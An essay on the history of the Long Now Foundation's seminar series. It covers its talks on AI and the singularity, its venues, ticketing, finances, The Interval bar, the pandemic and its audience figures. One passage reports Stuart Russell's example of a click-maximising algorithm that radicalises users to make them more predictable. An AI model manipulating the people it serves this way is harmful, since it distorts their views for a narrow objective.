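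Sterling later wrote in a comment on Edge that the singularity was "just not happening" and that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. Vinge had said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so Sterling was hasty to dismiss the singularity for a lack of symptoms partway through that period.

Kurzweil, an inventor, made the opposite case at the Herbst Theatre on 23 September 2005. According to the summary in the Long Now Foundation's podcast feed, he argued that people look at a short piece of an exponential curve and mistake it for a straight line. Ten years into the fifteen-year project to read the human genome, sceptics thought its slow progress had proved them right, but it finished on time. He showed many graphs of exponential growth, from processors and memory to gene sequencing. When one technology reaches its limits,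 he said, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Brand was impressed that the dot-com boom and crash did not show in the curve for online sales.

One of the summary's figures needs correcting. Brand wrote that, since the rate of progress doubles about every ten years, the next 90 years will bring changes equivalent to the last 10,000. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the next nine decades add up to 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 512), or 10,220 years of progress at the 2005 rate. But progress was slower in the past, and by the same method all of it adds up to only 20 such years (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on). The next decade would also bring 20. Taken literally, then, Kurzweil's law predicted as much progress between 2005 and 2015 as in all earlier history. Few people who lived through that decade would agree, but it is hard to know what to count to settle the matter,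 because "progress" is undefined, like the terms Sterling complained about.

Kurzweil expected computers to disappear into clothes and bodies by 2010, and tiny robots to enhance our nervous systems by 2030, when $1,000 would buy a thousand times the computing capacity of a brain. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), the only question that made him pause came from Brand, who asked through Kelly whether anything would or should remain slow. After a long silence, Kurzweil replied that "even meditation will go quicker", then added politely that it might seem slow.

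Kurzweil and Vinge disagreed most deeply about what sustains growth in computing power. Kurzweil treated this growth as a regularity that survives any particular failure. In Vinge's alternative future, it depends on customers who can do something useful with the power, and it stops when they lose interest. Vinge also expected the machines to pull ahead with shocking suddenness, while Kurzweil expected a gradual transition, or "soft takeoff", and told the audience that other believers thought him conservative for it.

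Unlike Vinge and Kurzweil, Sterling thought governments and scientists could delay a technology if they cared enough. Kurzweil said at dinner that strict American rules on stem cells would not slow the field, because researchers would get around them by working in other countries or using other methods. Vinge saw a single break in history, while Sterling expected many messy singularities on different schedules and thought the people living after them would find their lives quite ordinary.

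Twelve days after Kurzweil's talk, Freeman Dyson called the acceleration an illusion. In Dyson, Dyson and Dyson's *The Difficulty of Looking Far Ahead* (2005), he said his mother had seen more change than he had, because she went from travelling in a pony cart to crossing the ocean in a jet.

### From possible minds to symbiosis

The foundation returned to AI on 25 February 2019, when John Brockman, a literary agent and the publisher of Edge, interviewed three contributors to his new essay collection: the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Brockman had known Brand since 1965, and Brand had written a blurb for the book. The foundation's page for Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019) has only the advance notice and no summary by Brand, so the best account comes from a guest at the speaker dinner, who published some quotations in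 *The Long Now Panel on Possible Minds* (2019).

Russell's example was the social media algorithm built to get as many clicks as possible. Besides choosing what to show users, it can get more clicks by changing them, because someone with extreme opinions is more predictable. Russell then claimed that fifty lines of code had destroyed the EU, NATO and democracy, which was plainly untrue of at least the first two. Despite this exaggeration, his example shows that a machine with a badly chosen goal can do harm without becoming cleverer than people. This is a more practical worry than Vinge's four hours.

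Brooks warned against judging a machine's abilities from one performance, as we can with a person. Gopnik said that deep learning was good at finding statistical patterns but limited at thinking up new ideas, a view that was reasonable in 2019 but is now out of date. In a clip in the Long Now Foundation's *Alison Gopnik on the Long Term Future of AI*, she predicts that AI will change humanity profoundly and that we will not notice.

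By 2025 the speakers were more interested in what AI is made from and what it resembles. The artist and scholar Kate Crawford connected AI image models with a centuries-long history of extraction. One of her examples was latex cable insulation, whose production devastated rubber forests. Kelly asked her what a responsible, non-extractive AI might look like, but the description in the Long Now Foundation's feed leaves out her answer.

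Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, argued that computation is part of the nature of life, and that living things have always combined to make larger ones. On this view, people and their machines are parts of one system. George Dyson had said something similar in the series' third talk. In Brand's *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Dyson described computation as still a parasite on us but probably becoming part of life.

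Agüera y Arcas was due back on 22 October 2026 with the writer and broadcaster Baratunde Thurston, in the theatre where Vinge had spoken. Their talk, *On Interdependence* (2026), was announced as a conversation about how cooperation, "rather than dominance", will shape our survival over the next 10,000 years. Thurston was to draw on Indigenous ideas of interdependence, and Agüera y Arcas on symbiosis with AI. Nature is full of both cooperation and parasites, and partners such as bees and flowers had millions of years to adjust to each other. The analogy with nature shows that a good relationship with AI is possible, but it gives little help in judging whether we have one.

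### How many talks were about AI

The table includes a talk if its title, the book it is based on or the foundation's description is mainly about AI, robots or the singularity. The first seven come from the Long Now Foundation's list of 285 past talks to October 2024, and the next four come from its podcast feed for talks between February 2025 and March 2026. The table does not cover the last weeks of 2024, January 2025 or the months from April to September 2026.

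| Year | Speaker | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Bruce Sterling | The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole |
| 2005 | Ray Kurzweil | Kurzweil's Law |
| 2007 | Vernor Vinge | What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen? |
| 2019 | John Brockman and panel | Possible Minds |
| 2019 | Ian McEwan | Machines Like Me |
| 2020 | Genevieve Bell | The 4th Industrial Revolution: Responsible & Secure AI |
| 2021 | Kate Darling | The New Breed (on robots and animals) |
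| 2025 | K Allado-McDowell | On Neural Media |
| 2025 | Kim Carson | Inspired by Intelligence |
| 2025 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas | What is Intelligence? |
| 2025 | Kate Crawford | Mapping Empires |
| 2026 | Baratunde Thurston and Blaise Agüera y Arcas | On Interdependence |

Seven talks out of 285 is about 2.5 per cent. Including two borderline cases, George Dyson on large-scale computing in 2004 and the novelist Daniel Suarez on "bot-mediated reality" in 2008, would raise the share to just over 3 per cent. Counting mostly by title will miss speakers who discussed AI in talks on other subjects, as Kelly may well have done in his talks on technology. Even so, the gap between Vinge in 2007 and Brockman in 2019 is surprising, since deep learning transformed the field in those years. In the recent feed, the share is four talks out of ten.

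Loss of control over AI was hardly ever the main subject. Suarez came closest, if his talk followed his novel *Daemon*, in which a program goes on acting in the world after its author's death. Sterling asked the related question of how society could restrain a technology, but he did not discuss how to restrain a machine with aims of its own. Vinge mentioned extermination only in an aside and a joke. The *Possible Minds* talk was the best opportunity to discuss the subject. On the Edge page for Brockman's book *Possible Minds*, a Publishers Weekly reviewer describes the dangers of AI as the major question on which all the contributors agreed. But at the talk, Russell shared the stage with two colleagues who, judging from the guest's quotations, mostly talked about children, learning and what machines could not yet do.

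## Halls, recordings and audience from Fort Mason to Long Now Talks

The seminars had no permanent hall, so Kurzweil and Vinge spoke in different buildings. In 2005 the Long Now Foundation advised people to arrive early at lower Fort Mason and look for the signs. Will Jarvis spoke about time capsules at the Fort Mason Conference Center that May, according to an old copy of the foundation's home page. A few early talks took place elsewhere in the city, such as Schweickart's at the Presidio and Kurzweil's at the Herbst Theatre. The Herbst Theatre is near City Hall and is easy to confuse with the Herbst Pavilion at Fort Mason, where Eno opened the series.

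By 2007 the usual venue was the Cowell Theater, on one of Fort Mason's piers. Vinge spoke there that February, and Ferguson and Schwartz debated there the next year. The theater also hosted a 2011 talk on ten thousand years of Californian ecology (Rhizome's listing, *Laura Cunningham presents Ten Millennia of California Ecology*).

The foundation hired bigger halls as its audience grew. For Eno's return with Hillis on 21 January 2014, it hired the Palace of Fine Arts, which it estimated held about 900 people. It also used the SFJAZZ Center, a concert hall. Every December it filled the Castro Theatre, one of its largest venues, for the film archivist Rick Prelinger, who showed old footage of San Francisco and the surrounding area. Audience members called out the places they recognised, and Brand described the evening as "a big community memory fest". Prelinger has 17 entries in the foundation's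 list of past talks, more than anyone else. According to the foundation, he was due to show a new film on two nights at the Herbst Theatre in December 2025.

### Tickets, members and sponsors

The seminars were free at first, with a suggested donation of $10. After more than five years, the halls had become too small, and the hosts had turned people away from two events in a row. Under the new arrangement described in the Long Now Foundation's *Ticketed Long Now Events*, anyone could guarantee a seat by paying $10 in advance, and members could reserve free seats for themselves and one guest. Some people could still get in free, either to watch on a screen in the lobby or to take extra theatre seats released just before the start. Ticket holders who arrived after 7.25 might also have to watch from the lobby.

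This mild form of ticketing gave regular visitors a good reason to join. At the Palace of Fine Arts, each member could get one free ticket and buy one more, and the foundation warned that members might take every seat. People new to the foundation could then find it very hard to get into a public talk.

Membership cost $100 a year in 2014, when Brand told Edge that it brought in about a third of the foundation's income, as tuition fees do for a college. The foundation's tax returns for 2012 and 2024 show smaller shares. Siviq's *The Long Now Foundation*, which republishes figures from the 2012 return, lists $241,859 in membership dues, which was 7 per cent of that year's revenue. In 2024 dues came to $678,100, or 16 per cent. The share could have been higher in 2014, but dues would have had to triple in two years to reach a third.

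The 2012 return is also the best evidence of what the seminars cost. The foundation spent $165,031 on them that year, an average of nearly $12,000 for each of the 14 events on its list, including Prelinger's film. Ticket sales brought in $24,423, about 15 per cent of the cost, but the foundation attributed $213,101 in revenue to the series. It recorded $60,000 of income simply as "Seminars", which may have been sponsorship.

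The foundation has offered sponsorships at $5,000 and $15,000 a year. Both include reserved seats for the sponsor and a guest at every seminar. The $15,000 sponsorship also includes dinner with the speaker after each talk, while the $5,000 one includes four dinners of the sponsor's choice. The first sponsor was the chemist George Cowan. Later sponsors included Eno, Schwartz, Rumsey, Dychtwald and Brand, so some of the people who appeared on stage also helped fund the seminars. Most of them were already close to the foundation, so they seem more likely to have been supporting a friend's project than buying a place on the programme.

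### A bar at Fort Mason

In June 2006 the foundation moved into a former army forge and machine shop at Fort Mason and opened a museum and shop there. After some of the seminars, people returned to the museum to drink wine among the clock prototypes and keep talking. The foundation wrote in 2013 that these receptions had given it the idea for a permanent salon. It had in mind the English coffeehouses and French salons of the Enlightenment, where people with no place at court or in a university could join in serious conversation. It promised events "like the SALT talks but smaller and more intimate".

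Alexander Rose, the executive director, had another argument for a bar. He had begun to study the world's longest-lived organisations and noticed that many made or served alcohol, according to the Long Now Foundation (2024). Some colleagues were sceptical, but he persuaded the board, and a campaign raised almost $1 million for the building work.

Rose's argument has a gap. There have been so many taverns and breweries that we should expect to find some very old ones even if selling drink doesn't help an organisation survive. To know whether it helps, he would also have to count the ones that closed.

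Brand gave Edge a simpler reason, money, and called the bar "the actual business model". According to ProPublica's *Long Now Foundation*, a summary of the tax returns, the foundation lost $737 on the goods it sold in 2013 and made $527,244 on them in 2015, the bar's first full year. These figures subtract the cost of the goods but not the cost of bar staff. In 2024 the foundation made $603,624 by the same measure, but the return that Siviq republished lists $1,231,472 in expenses for the bar. That was a year of renovation, and private events may have brought in more income, but on these figures drink sales did not cover the bar's expenses and left no surplus for the lecture series or the clock.

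The Interval officially opened on Sunday 15 June 2014. Rachel Sussman, who photographs very old living things and had given a seminar on them in 2010, gave the first talk there two days before the opening. The Long Now Foundation (2014) expected to hold talks there mostly on Tuesdays. According to the Long Now Foundation's *The Interval at Long Now*, talks tended to sell out because the room was small, and members could buy tickets before the public.

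These evenings became a second series, Conversations at The Interval, while the seminars continued in larger halls. Rose curated the new series, according to Edge's note on him in his *How to Create an Institution That Lasts 10,000 Years*. The Long Now Foundation's *The Conversations at The Interval* lists talks on subjects from the refrigeration of food to the volunteers who helped write the Oxford English Dictionary. It also includes talks on AI that are missing from the seminar list. In October 2019 the journalist Jacob Ward asked whether people would lose skills that they handed over to AI, and a month later another speaker discussed robots in Greek myth. Counting only the listed seminars therefore understates how often the foundation covered AI.

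The two series later overlapped, and eight talks between October 2022 and March 2024 are in both lists, including Denise Hearn's on economic stories. Fort Mason Center now describes The Interval as the host of the foundation's lecture series, but the foundation still uses other halls. It scheduled its *Art & Science at the Nevada Bristlecone Preserve* (2026) for The Interval on 29 September 2026, and Thurston and Agüera y Arcas for the Cowell Theater on 22 October.

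### Recordings and the pandemic

By 2005, the foundation offered free downloads of the seminars. After it began selling tickets, it kept the audio free for everyone and gave members high-quality video with chapters and a searchable transcript. The Interval later had its own podcast with a selection of the talks from the bar, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Podcasts*. FORA.tv, a website for recorded talks, also carried video of the seminars.

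Brand compared this arrangement with the music business. He said musicians could hardly make money from recordings any more, but those with a strong enough following were doing better than ever from concerts. The foundation had even less reason to charge for recordings, since it wanted its ideas to spread.

The 2020 pandemic closed the halls, and the recordings became the main way to attend. The last talk at The Interval before the break was on 11 February. On 14 April the Long Now Foundation held *Long Conversation 02020* (2020), which it called its "first mass virtual event" of the pandemic. Two people talked for 20 minutes without a script, then one left and another joined, and the conversation continued this way through a series of board members and guests. The format came from a 2009 performance in London.

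The foundation then put its livestreams on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. It announced that they were "now public", which suggests that they had previously been for members only. The pandemic therefore made the talks easier to attend for people in other countries who weren't members.

It also changed the number of talks. The seminar list gained 13 entries between the December film shows of 2018 and 2019, and 18 over the next year. But The Interval's own talks fell from 13 in 2019 to two in 2020, so the total fell from 26 to 20. Talks did not return to the bar until April 2022.

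The foundation ended 2020 with a surplus of $366,928 despite its empty rooms. Between 2019 and 2020 its income from programmes fell from $701,253 to $242,313, and its net sales of goods fell from $580,968 to $167,963. The bar, which was supposed to keep the foundation going, had mostly stopped earning. Contributions rose by almost $900,000, which made up for the lost income.

### New name, new hosts

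The Long Now Foundation seems to have renamed the series gradually. In April 2024, the podcast's page still used the title Seminars About Long-term Thinking and described Brand as curator and host. But another web page from about the same time, with Hearn's January 2024 talk at the top, already used the name Long Now Talks. Around the beginning of 2025, the foundation invited people to its "newly relaunched Long Now Talks". The relaunch therefore probably came in late 2024 or soon after, when the new name was already in use.

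The same announcement introduced new leaders. Rebecca Lendl, who had been interim executive director since early 2023, took the job permanently, and Patrick Dowd became president of the board, a post Brand had held. Dowd, who had advised on the relaunch, called himself "a curator and host of Long Now Talks" in an essay on his plans and said he wanted to draw more on ideas from outside the West and on the intelligence of other species.

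It is harder to say when Brand stopped being the regular host. The podcast description from April 2024 may have been out of date, and other people had sometimes hosted before then, as when Kelly interviewed the novelist Neal Stephenson at The Interval in June 2019. The change was clear by spring 2025, when the writer Michael Pollan hosted Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, two journalists with a new book on American government. Kelly hosted Crawford later that year. The foundation's 2024 tax return still listed Brand as a director.

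The Long Now Foundation now releases the recordings in a single podcast feed called Long Now. The audio files' addresses still include a folder called "salt", after the series' old name.

### How many people heard the talks

Almost every audience figure comes from Brand or the foundation, and they count quite different things.

| Date | Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Usually over 500 | Brand | People at a live seminar |
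| 2014 | 700,000 a year | Brand, as a guess | Downloads of video and audio |
| 2024 | 30,000 a year | Long Now Foundation | Visits to The Interval, mostly as a bar and café |
| About 2024 | Over 12,000 in 65 countries | Long Now Foundation | Members, possibly including past ones |
| 2026 | More than 400 | Long Now Foundation | Speakers |
| 2026 | "Millions" | Long Now Foundation | People reached by podcast and video |

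Brand's figure for live audiences is believable because the foundation had outgrown its earlier halls by then and was booking one with 900 seats. If every ticket cost $10, the 2012 tax return implies sales of about 2,440 tickets, or roughly 175 per event. An audience of 500 would then mean that most people came in free, as members, guests, sponsors or late arrivals. That is quite possible, since members and their guests had free seats, but the return cannot confirm it.

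Brand's figure of 700,000 downloads needs more caution. He introduced it with "I guess", and he was imprecise elsewhere in the interview, saying the talks had been running for 12 years when it was not quite 11. Even if he was right, the figure doesn't measure how many people listened. Somebody whose podcast program fetched every new talk would account for 12 or more downloads a year, whether or not they played any of them. The foundation had held 143 seminars by late 2013, and Brand said that people still went back to the early ones. Spread over that many recordings, 700,000 downloads comes to about 4,900 each. That is a respectable audience for a talk on a subject like Saharan archaeology, and perhaps ten times the number in the hall, but it is far from a mass audience.

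The old seminar list alone does not support the claim of more than 400 speakers. It has 285 entries up to October 2024, but 20 of them are for a single event in 2010, another Long Conversation, with one entry for the whole evening and one for each of its 19 parts. Even if repeat speakers are counted once for each event, so that Prelinger counts 17 times, the list gives a total of only a little over 300. The foundation was already claiming "over 400" by early 2025, so it was probably including the speakers at The Interval. That would be a fair way to count, but the total would then cover the foundation's talks in general, not just the seminars that Brand started.

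The foundation's figure of 12,000 members is hard to reconcile with the $678,100 in dues it reported for 2024. The cheapest membership is $8 a month, or $96 a year, so 12,000 people paying at least that much would have brought in at least $1.15 million. The foundation wrote that the talks "have been supported by" these members, so the figure may include everyone who had ever joined.

"Millions" is the vaguest of the claims, because the foundation does not say whether it is counting different people, views or downloads, or over how many years. Dowd says the YouTube channel alone has an audience of millions, while the foundation's page for the talks gives that figure for the podcast and videos combined. If Brand's guess was about right, downloads would have passed two million within three years, so the talks could easily have been played millions of times without reaching millions of different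 people.

No independent count of the audience appears to exist, and no outside critic seems to have examined the foundation's figures. The bloggers and campaigners who wrote about the series discussed particular evenings. Anyone could add up the public view counts on YouTube, but the total would not show how many viewers watched to the end or came back for another talk. Dowd wrote that for the foundation "success is measured in time, not scale". This is a reasonable standard for people who are building a 10,000-year clock, but they should still explain the large numbers they advertise.
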